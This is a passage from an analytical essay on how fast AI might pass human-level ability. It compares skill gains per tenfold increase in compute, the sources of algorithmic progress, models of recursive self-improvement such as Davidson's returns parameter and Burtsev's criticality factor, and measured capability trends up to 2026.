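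LLMs have moved through parts of the human range much faster. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), Greenblatt converts exam results into standard deviations of human test-takers. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 by 1.2 on the American law school admission test, 1.4 on the verbal part of a graduate admission test and 1.9 on calculus, but only 0.5 on the SAT. On Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, OpenAI's o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one better than o1. He found similar gains on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong school pupils. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the Codeforces gain was about two standard deviations in seven months. The best of two million people is about five standard deviations above the median, and at that pace a model would cover the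 distance in about a year and a half.

That is far shorter than 49 years but still long enough for several models to appear. A computer can also check the answers to these tasks, which makes them unusually easy to train for.

### What a tenfold increase in computation buys

Years are a poor unit for comparing the progress of chess programs and LLMs, because computing power and budgets grew at very different rates in the two cases. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the chess programs of 2006 had over 20 million times as much computation as those of 1957, as well as better algorithms. OpenAI needed a much smaller increase to get from o1-preview to o3. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large.

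He therefore asks how much skill AI gains each time effective compute grows tenfold. For LLMs at about the level of top experts, he estimates 1.2 standard deviations, though he says this really means "maybe a bit above 1" and could be far off. He assumes developers would also use some of the extra effective compute to run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero seems to have improved much more steeply. It began by playing random moves against itself. After three hours it played like a human amateur, according to Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data*. After 36 hours it was better than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months. It later beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

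Greenblatt read its progress off a published graph of one run. Between hours 15 and 40, its rating rose from about 2400 Elo, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4000, somewhat above the best. A player rated 1,600 points below another should win about one game in 10,000. To compare this with LLMs, we can divide the gain in skill by the number of tenfold increases in computation:

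standard deviations per tenfold = standard deviations gained / log₁₀(final computation / initial computation)

If there are 100,000 serious players, the thousandth-best is about 2.3 standard deviations above the median and the best about 4.3, a gap of roughly 1.9. The hardware was the same throughout, so computation rose by a factor of 40/15, or about 2.7, which is 0.43 of a tenfold increase. The gain per tenfold increase in computation is therefore 1.9/0.43, or about 4.5 standard deviations. With a million players, the gap is 1.7 and the gain is 3.9. Greenblatt treats a figure of nearly 4 as the naive reading. His best guess from AlphaGo Zero is 2–4, well above his figure for LLMs.

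He also gets high figures from human brains. Among people, one standard deviation in brain volume is about 12% and is associated with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. A brain ten times as large would be about 20 standard deviations larger, which implies an IQ 6 standard deviations higher. If a larger AI also needs proportionally more training data, making it ten times as large takes a hundred times the computation, and the gain per tenfold increase in computation falls to 3 standard deviations. This extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes. Age and harmful mutations can also shrink the brain and separately lower IQ, which would make size look more important than it is.

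The larger gains near human level that Greenblatt considers possible but unlikely would be 4–6 standard deviations per tenfold. He puts the present growth of effective compute at about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, the crossing from the median to the best person in a field of two million would take:

| Standard deviations gained per tenfold | Growth in effective compute needed | Time at fifteenfold a year |
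|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 15,000-fold | about three and a half years |
| 4 | about 18-fold | about 13 months |
| 6 | about 7-fold | about eight and a half months |

AI could cross the human range much faster if AIs took over AI research. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would then grow about a millionfold in a year. If that growth were steady, the three crossings would take about eight months, eleven weeks and seven weeks.

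### What one training run can show

Greenblatt cautions that the AlphaGo Zero figure may overstate the gain from more computation. He took both ratings from a single training run of a network whose size was fixed in advance. A developer with only 15 hours of computation would probably have chosen a smaller network, which might have reached 2400 sooner. In that case, the real increase in computation between the two levels was larger than 2.7-fold, and the gain per tenfold increase was smaller. DeepMind's final version did use a bigger network, and it seems to have needed more computation to reach both levels. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to a network later in training, and this change can abruptly improve its performance. Such an improvement reflects the training schedule rather than the value of more computation.

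AlphaGo Zero also searched through many possible moves before choosing one, and Greenblatt thinks the gain might be close to 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase without this search. LLMs that think for longer before they answer do something similar, so it isn't clear whether the gain with search or without it is the better comparison.

His most important caveat is that the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, probably moved through the human range much more slowly than 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. He calls this a guess from circumstantial evidence. If he's right, it supports his claim to Byrnes that human data makes ability rise more gradually near human level. Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which had no human games to learn from, so he would expect a steeper rise.

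Standard deviations may also be the wrong unit near the top of the range. Redwood Research has a second model in which each tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up the ranking of professionals by a factor of 20, for example from 2,000th to 100th. Getting from 1,000th to first would then take about 200 times as much effective compute, whereas 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase implies only about 20 times. Greenblatt suspects that the ranking model fits better among top humans, given how long past crossings took, but is too pessimistic about progress beyond them. He thinks the best Go program anyone could build today would beat the best player from a billion Earths, although that level isn't nearly as far above the human range as the ranking model implies.

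### A few large steps or many small ones

Effective compute grows partly through better algorithms, and a jump is more likely if those gains come in large steps. Grace (2013) studied algorithms for chess, Go and several other problems and found that they had mostly improved in small increments, along a fairly smooth curve. According to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she found that better algorithms had contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware.

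Algorithmic progress in language models looks less smooth. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They replaced the newer methods in a small modern Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference.

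The improvements also overlapped. Together they made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network that Transformers replaced, compared with 21.7 times if each had kept its full value when combined with the rest. Generous allowances, based on other studies, for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their parts for each word raised the total to about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain nearly 300 times as large.

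Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing efficiency by training models of several sizes. An LSTM, the older kind of network, reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can refer back directly to any earlier part of the text. The Transformer's advantage grew with model size. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach one level of accuracy and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

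The reason is that the errors of the two networks fall at different rates. Apart from a part that no model can remove, an LSTM's error shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the computation used in training, and a Transformer's in proportion to C^(−β). If an LSTM uses computation C, a Transformer can match it with C/f(C), where

f(C) = k C^(1 − α/β)

and k is a constant. If α and β are equal, f is the same at every scale, and the new design is simply worth a fixed multiple. Since β is larger, f keeps growing. On the figures in the paper, each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

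By extending these curves to the computation that developers used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency by 2023 | Share of the total (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other improvements they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

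The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The better balance between model size and data came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most extra computation into larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that data should grow as fast as model size. A crowded field missed this for about two years, and some of the best-funded laboratories may have used much of their computation badly in that time, but the mistake made less than a fourfold difference.

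The 72% depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two slopes by 25%, the two largest sources still supplied most of the gain. But they acknowledge that few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and a better method might narrow the gap with Transformers. They didn't run experiments on data, and their analysis stops at 2023, before models that reason at length became common. By another estimate, the change to such models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training computation.

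Their result supports Yudkowsky and Byrnes on one point. The Transformer, a single design change that a small team published in 2017, seems to have mattered more than all the other improvements together. But its effect grew gradually, as developers used more computation each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Transformers were about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2017 and several hundred times as efficient at the scale of 2023. Progress could therefore look smooth for years even though most of it came from one idea.

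A large algorithmic change near human level might take effect less gradually, because developers would already have the computation to use it fully. They might also be late to notice it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms may be worse than existing ones at small scales but better at large ones, so a researcher with a small budget would reject them. But an obscure group couldn't get far with such an algorithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only when there is enough training computation to use them, so a leap in their quality has no effect until someone has more chips.

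### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ so much

Researchers disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress as well as its sources. Estimates of the rate run from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. Algorithms alone would deliver a tenfold gain in just over two years at the low estimate and in less than seven months at the high one.

The low figures mostly measure how efficiently a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues found that this efficiency doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' total works out to 2.1-fold a year. Even these figures may be too high, because models that use more computation also tend to use newer methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Whitfill argues that correcting for this might cut the estimated total by a factor of about ten.

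The high figures come from measuring how much less computation developers need to match an older model's test scores. This includes gains from better data, training on tasks like those in the test, and *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Data alone can make a big difference. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate about these estimates, compares three families of models on a test of common sense. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of the other two families, from 2023, with about a tenth of the computation, even though it divided that computation between model size and training data in an older, less efficient way. The commenter could find no algorithm that obviously explained this. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author argued that most progress in the first stage of training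 now comes from data.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. If a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year with 4.1 times as much computation as the year before, its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, even though nobody has discovered anything new. This happens because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The same algorithms show no improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer of the same size.

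The threefold figure is probably more relevant to takeoff. A high rate of catching up shows how quickly last year's best model becomes cheap, which is very important for how many people can have it. But developers at the frontier can't advance by distilling a better model, because nobody has trained one yet. If their algorithmic gains were sixtyfold a year, and each tenfold gain added 1.2 standard deviations, their models would improve by more than two standard deviations a year even without new chips. Some recent models have improved that fast at programming and mathematics, but they also used far more computation.

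### How far one large step would take AI

We can estimate the effect of an advance as large as the Transformer that came when AI was at the level of a median professional. The estimate gives only the general size of the effect, because efficiency at predicting text is a rough guide to skill.

| Size of the step | At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold | At 4 per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold (better balance of size and data) | 0.7 | 2.3 |
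| 77-fold (Transformers in 2017) | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 352-fold (early Transformers by 2023) | 3.1 | 10.2 |

The best person in a field of two million is about five standard deviations above the median. At the rate Greenblatt estimates for LLMs, even the largest of these steps would leave an AI that started at the median well short of the best human. The step would still be an enormous advance, and it would take an AI that was already close to the best human well above everyone. But a 352-fold gain is only a little over two years of growth at fifteenfold a year, so developers would get progress they already expected about two years early.

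At 2 per tenfold increase in computation, the bottom of Greenblatt's range for AlphaGo Zero, a 77-fold step would also stop short of the best human, but at 4 it would take an AI from the median to far beyond any human. Byrnes expects that kind of jump. An algorithmic step no larger than one that has already happened could produce it, but only if skill rose with computation more than three times as steeply as it has in LLMs. The best evidence for such a rise comes from AlphaGo Zero, which learned a single board game without human data. A method that could also learn from everything people have written would more likely improve at the original AlphaGo's rate, which Greenblatt guesses was a good deal slower.

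## What happens when AI does AI research

Most of these estimates assume that people find the better algorithms. Once AI systems do much of that work, every improvement in AI also improves the workforce looking for the next one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, but people define the term differently. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers found that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. AI already meets the loosest definition, because engineers use LLMs to write the code that trains new ones. The dispute about takeoff is over how strong the feedback will become and how suddenly.

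Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to speed up research noticeably before any AI is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees with that order but complained that readers take "before" to mean five years before, when it could mean five days. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time in evolutionary terms. He guessed that the same step in AI might take a month, or possibly an hour. An AI could also read its own code, copy itself and experiment on the copies, which people have never been able to do.

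### The reactor analogy

Yudkowsky's main illustration is a nuclear reactor. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before. Yudkowsky pointed out that a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001 lead to very different outcomes. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and its factor is *k*, it has 1,000 × *k*^*n* after *n* generations:

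| Generations | Neutrons if the factor is 0.999 | Neutrons if the factor is 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 3,000 | 50 | about 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 7 | about 148,000 |
| 7,000 | about 1 | about 1.1 million |

So a 0.2% difference in the factor can decide whether a process dies out or explodes. But the table compares two reactors whose factors never change. In AI research, the factor would change as AI improved, and it would have to pass through the values in between. If it rose steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 over ten years, it would go from 0.999 to 1.001 in about a week, and nothing dramatic would happen that week.

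The time each generation takes matters too. A reactor can go through thousands of generations in seconds. If an AI company trained two generations of models a year, 7,000 generations would take 3,500 years, and a factor of 1.001 would be indistinguishable from 1. For AI to take off quickly, the factor has to rise well above 1 or the generations have to become much shorter. Yudkowsky expects AI to shorten them, which is plausible for changes to code but harder to achieve for changes that require a new training run.

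Both sides can find support in the history of the first reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942, and Yudkowsky notes that an hour before it reached the threshold, it was a reactor that almost worked. But the team knew the threshold was close. Below the threshold, a reactor multiplies the neutrons from a steady outside source, eventually by a factor of 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Fermi measured this rise as his team added layers of graphite and uranium, and he could predict which layer would bring the reactor to the threshold.

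Human researchers are like the outside source. If AI approached its threshold slowly, each human discovery would lead to increasing amounts of further progress, and people could measure the increase. They would get much less warning if a single change raised the factor from 0.5 to 1.5.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out a similar factor for AI research:

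*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* measures how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit left after testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is greater than 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next.

In this model the growth rate passes smoothly through zero at the threshold, so a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress. Spending more on research speeds everything up without necessarily changing *R*. Even with unlimited researchers, the effects of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* per cycle. If *R* is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is a factor of 2.25 per year.

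Burtsev also shows that an industry can cross the threshold even when no single company has. Suppose two companies each have a factor of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's. Their combined factor is 1.1, which is above the threshold. A government that checked each company separately could miss this.

Smooth growth through the threshold supports Christiano's claim that feedback alone doesn't cause a jump. It gives less assurance that people would have warning, because the most important change might not show up on anyone's graph when it happens.

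### Fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky had made a more general argument about feedback in 2008. He said that whatever did the improving had so far stayed fairly constant, as when evolution improved brains and human brains improved technology. When an AI improves itself, he expected the process either to run out of improvements quickly or to explode. A gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he thought AI was unlikely to hit this "soft takeoff keyhole". Computers were improving exponentially with people doing the research, and he said it would be very odd if the curve kept the same shape once the improving computers did the research.

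*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* accepts much of this but denies that it implies a jump. If AI at human level can improve itself very fast, progress must speed up at some point before AI reaches that level, but the speed-up could be gradual. There would be a jump only if self-improvement went suddenly from impossible to possible.

A reader of the 2021 transcripts suggested a simple model, which we can write as:

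d*q*/d*t* = *h* + *cq*

In one model, AI has quality *q*, people improve it at a constant rate *h*, and AI improves itself at a rate proportional to its quality, *cq*. When AI contributes as much as people do, *cq* equals *h*, and progress is twice as fast as it would be with people alone. The rate of progress never jumps, although AI later does nearly all the work. Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model, but he expected growth to be faster than exponential after AI took over. He could imagine models in which AI went quickly from much slower than people to much faster, and he wanted to know which one Yudkowsky had in mind.

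Another reader compared Yudkowsky's view to a steam locomotive that can't move by itself until somebody adds a missing part. That part would explain a jump, but it represents a key insight of the kind Byrnes expects. The feedback from AI doing AI research only determines what happens after somebody finds that insight.

### The returns parameter

Davidson turned the choice between fizzling and exploding into a number that researchers can try to estimate. He defines *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *S* is software efficiency and *E* is total effort so far, then in suitable units

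*S* = *E*^*r*, and d*E*/d*t* = *S*

Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes only 71% as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work, so it takes twice as long. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below. The results look like this if the first doubling takes six months:

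| *r* | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 years | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | about 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | about 3 years |
| 2 | 1.5 months | about 20 months |

All five curves are continuous, even when *r* is 2. In that case, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 and a half months, but real software would reach some limit first.

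Yudkowsky is right that only an *r* of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth. But the range of values that give a gradual takeoff is wider than he suggests, because a takeoff covers a limited gain. Over a thousandfold gain, any *r* between 0.8 and 1.2 gives a takeoff that lasts years, unless it starts very fast. If the first doubling took six days, the ten doublings needed would take only about five months at an *r* of 0.8, even though each would take longer than the last.

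In his report, Davidson gave about a 65% chance that software improvements alone would produce accelerating growth. His median guess was that this would continue for a gain of 100 to 1,000 times, after which returns would fall too low to sustain it. In 2025 he and Thomas Houlden, working with the research group Forethought, put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first automates AI research, with a central estimate of about 1.2. They gave roughly a 60% chance that such accelerating growth would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Their range for *r* includes both rapid fading and rapid acceleration, so their central estimate is only weak evidence that the loop would speed up.

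### Davidson's compute-centric model

In Davidson's main model, AI speeds up AI research before it can automate all of it. By the time AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, he expects it to have automated at least 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would make that research about 1.3 times as fast. Automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast. The faster research then produces better AI, which automates more research. In his simulations, this feedback shortens the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

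He gave these probabilities for how long it would take, assuming AGI arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | Cognitive tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

The interval is longer for AI research because it starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it can already do more than a fifth of AI research, and progress has sped up. The results also depend heavily on how much computation AGI needs. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. With a median of 10^31, he would put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at about 40%.

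An example from Davidson's report shows why he expects progress to be very fast by the end. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the easy discoveries are gone, and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But a company that can train AGI can also run many copies of it. If the training run uses 10^32 operations over four months, a tenth of the same computing power could run about 100 million AGIs. If they shared the work perfectly, the first doubling would take two weeks, though Davidson estimates about a month.

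If later doublings followed the formula above, ten of them would take about two years at an *r* of 0.8 and about six months at 1.2. The assumption that 100 million AIs can share the work almost perfectly therefore matters at least as much as *r*.

Davidson allows for bottlenecks with a standard formula from economics, which measures how well one input can replace another. We can simplify it to research with two equally important inputs, *L*, the labour AI can supply, and *K*, everything it can't:

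speed = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Davidson uses a ρ of −0.5, taken from the economic cases he thinks are most similar. If *K* stays at 1, 100 times as much labour makes research 3.3 times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it more than four times as fast. AI could escape this limit by taking over tasks that used to be part of *K*, but some of *K* may be computation or factories.

Davidson expects AI to automate its own research before most other work, which would make Christiano's economic forecast less likely to come true. He thinks that if companies and regulators are slow to accept AI, putting well-behaved AI to work on nearly all tasks could take about ten years, even if the technology is ready in three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a more extreme case, in which AI rapidly improves at work that computers can check, such as optimising algorithms, but not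 at most of the work people pay for. AI research would then accelerate while economic output stayed close to its trend.

### Harder ideas and scarce computation

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the singularity hypothesis" that ideas get harder to find. His main example, according to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, is chip making. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by one estimate the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, so they kept up the pace only by putting in far more work.

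The value of *r* in this example supports an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose roughly eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, so *r* was about 5. Progress can accelerate while productivity falls, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough, and in the AI case the improvements would supply more researchers. However, better chip designs have to go through factories first, which makes that loop much slower than one that needs only software.

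Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. Exponentially better hardware has brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. But a company with twice the computation can run twice as many AI researchers even if none of them is smarter, so this objection is stronger against extreme intelligence than against fast research. His stronger argument is that a period of accelerating returns doesn't prove that returns will keep accelerating. Burtsev finds that if progress becomes ever harder near some limit and the feedback stays bounded, *R* must eventually fall below 1. That makes an endless explosion unlikely, but a temporary one could still take AI far past human ability.

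Experiments may be a tighter constraint than ideas. According to one estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest went into experiments and other development work. Millions of AI researchers could propose far more experiments than anyone could run. But they could also choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, which would ease the constraint. Attempts to estimate how well labour can replace computation have been inconclusive. An OpenAI employee who defended Davidson's model guessed that colleagues with access to AGIs as good as themselves but 100 times as fast would make progress about ten times as fast. At that rate, a decade of research would take a year despite the severe bottleneck.

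Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI is improving AI, but that much of the gain is lost and the process won't bring a fast takeoff. In an earlier post, *State of play of AI progress*, he described AI research as messy work that depends on exploring data and developing intuitions. When his team trained Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that an AI optimizing for a narrow score would make many like it.

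Lambert was responding to *AI 2027*, in which AI eventually speeds up AI research a hundredfold or more. A commenter pointed out that the scenario already allows for much of this messiness. It assumes that AIs better than any human programmer would make research only five times as fast. It also assumes that people without AI help would need about five more years to build AIs that could do all of AI research. Those AIs would amount to about 8 million workers but would speed up progress only about 25-fold. The commenter thought the fivefold figure was too high and expected about threefold.

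The reply is right that messy research doesn't rule out a large speed-up. But the scenario depends on AI becoming as good as the best researchers at judging what to try, and success at writing code is weak evidence that it will.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Observers keep reporting that AI can contribute to advanced research without human help, but that it picks only the low-hanging fruit. This could cause a short burst of progress. Suppose a program has two steps that take equally long, and AI can speed up only one. Even if that step becomes instant, the whole program is only twice as fast. Progress then returns to the pace at which people can improve the other step, unless AI learns to improve it too.

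### Measurements from 2026

AI companies report that AI does much more of their own work than it used to. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its staff wrote code themselves in the company's early years, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and then let AI agents write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, the company's model Claude wrote 80% of its code in 2026, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its programming agent, Claude Code. Code output per person was eight times as high.

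More code doesn't mean proportionally faster research, because an engineer who writes code faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Technical workers who answered a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff said a later model made them about four times as productive. But people may misjudge their own productivity.

METR tested AI agents on a more independent measure, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. It also reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, a figure METR considers very uncertain. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and the models made only small contributions. The test was hard because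 people had already found the easy improvements, but an AI that sustains its own progress would also have to keep improving after the easy improvements run out.

The most direct attempt to measure the feedback comes from Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight colleagues. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for progress to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computation. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the result is above 1:

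- The return to research, which is essentially Davidson's *r*. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year while research effort has also grown about threefold, so they put it at 1.
- The effect of better algorithms on ability. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and use a value of 6.5. On that figure, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
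- The effect of one more point of ability on research productivity. This is the hardest to measure. It has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. From engineers' reports, they estimate about 9%.

The product is about 0.59, so in the reactor analogy, AI research is well below the threshold. The feedback still multiplies the effect of human work by 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4. A lasting 10% increase in research effort from outside the loop would eventually raise efficiency by about a quarter.

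We shouldn't put much weight on the gap between 9% and 15%. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year, counting improvements at every stage of training. With that estimate and the other figures unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But total research effort may now be growing much faster than the threefold a year they assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months.

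Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, and they write in the METR note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how much each gain in ability speeds up the next project. Tracking those measurements over several generations of models could show the factor approaching 1 before progress visibly accelerates.

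## What AI progress since 2018 says about each view

We can learn something about takeoff before anyone publishes those measurements. When Christiano wrote his essay in 2018, language models could barely keep to one subject for a paragraph. By 2026 they were writing most of the code at Anthropic. If AI's ability tends to jump, some jumps may already have happened. People should also be paying a lot for weak AI already if it is as useful as Christiano thinks.

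### Has ability risen smoothly?

A single test measures several years of progress poorly, because early models get nearly everything wrong and later ones get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining dozens of tests. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. On that scale, GPT-4 scores about 126, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores about 162.

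The best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest model 167, which makes the rate since GPT-5 about 16 points a year. The rate stayed this steady even though AI companies handed over much of their programming to AI during this period. Globaia, a website that plots Epoch's data, gives a later record of 174, but it puts GPT-4 at 122, so the scale may have changed. If it hasn't, progress sped up in late 2026.

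Epoch AI estimates that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024. Companies then began to release reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this training have gained only 6 points a year.

We can measure the change with the formula that AI Impacts used for older technologies. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6 when the record was 130. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about 13 months. The old record was almost three months old, so o1-mini came roughly ten months early. By December, o1 had put the record about 19 months ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts ignored jumps worth less than ten years of progress, and Greenblatt's threshold for a sudden jump in AI was two years.

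Even so, a forecast that extended the old trend would have been far too low. At 6 points a year, the record would have risen from 130 in June 2024 to about 143 in September 2026, when it was actually 167. That gap is four years of progress at the old rate. If the old rate was nearer 8 points a year, as the 90% estimate implies, the forecast would have been higher and the gap about two and a half years. Nobody could have extrapolated this progress from the scores of 2023 alone, though it looks smooth on a graph drawn in 2026. Kosoy had suggested that new ideas change the slope of a curve more often than they cause a sudden jump, and reasoning models mostly changed the slope.

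Both Christiano and Yudkowsky could claim reasoning models as support. Christiano expected LLMs to rise gradually to human level with routine changes, while Yudkowsky expected them to need at least one big change in how they work, which reasoning models might be. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that within a few months, companies used more computation when running their models, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, and had the models write out their reasoning. Researchers had known about all three for years, and neither man had said beforehand which changes he would count as routine.

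Epoch AI also tested whether the acceleration was a one-time change of pace or likely to continue. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of four measures of ability, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so the data up to April 2026 couldn't rule out continuing acceleration.

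The fourth measure, from a test called WeirdML, didn't speed up. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Companies haven't trained their models much for such conditions, though the test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models to compare with later ones. The other three measures rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to check, which includes much of what people do for a living.

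The shape of any such curve also depends on its scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The size of a point depends on the statistical model used to build the index, and a different statistical model could turn the straight line into a curve.

The small gaps between companies are harder to explain away. DeepSeek's R1 came within 3 points of o1 about a month after o1 set its record. Claude Fable 5 scored less than a point higher than a model OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier, and two other models came within 2 points of Fable 5 by the end of July. No company has yet left the others far behind, which is what Christiano would expect in a crowded field.

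METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later corrected its method, which cut some recent figures by up to 20%. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, or eightfold growth a year.

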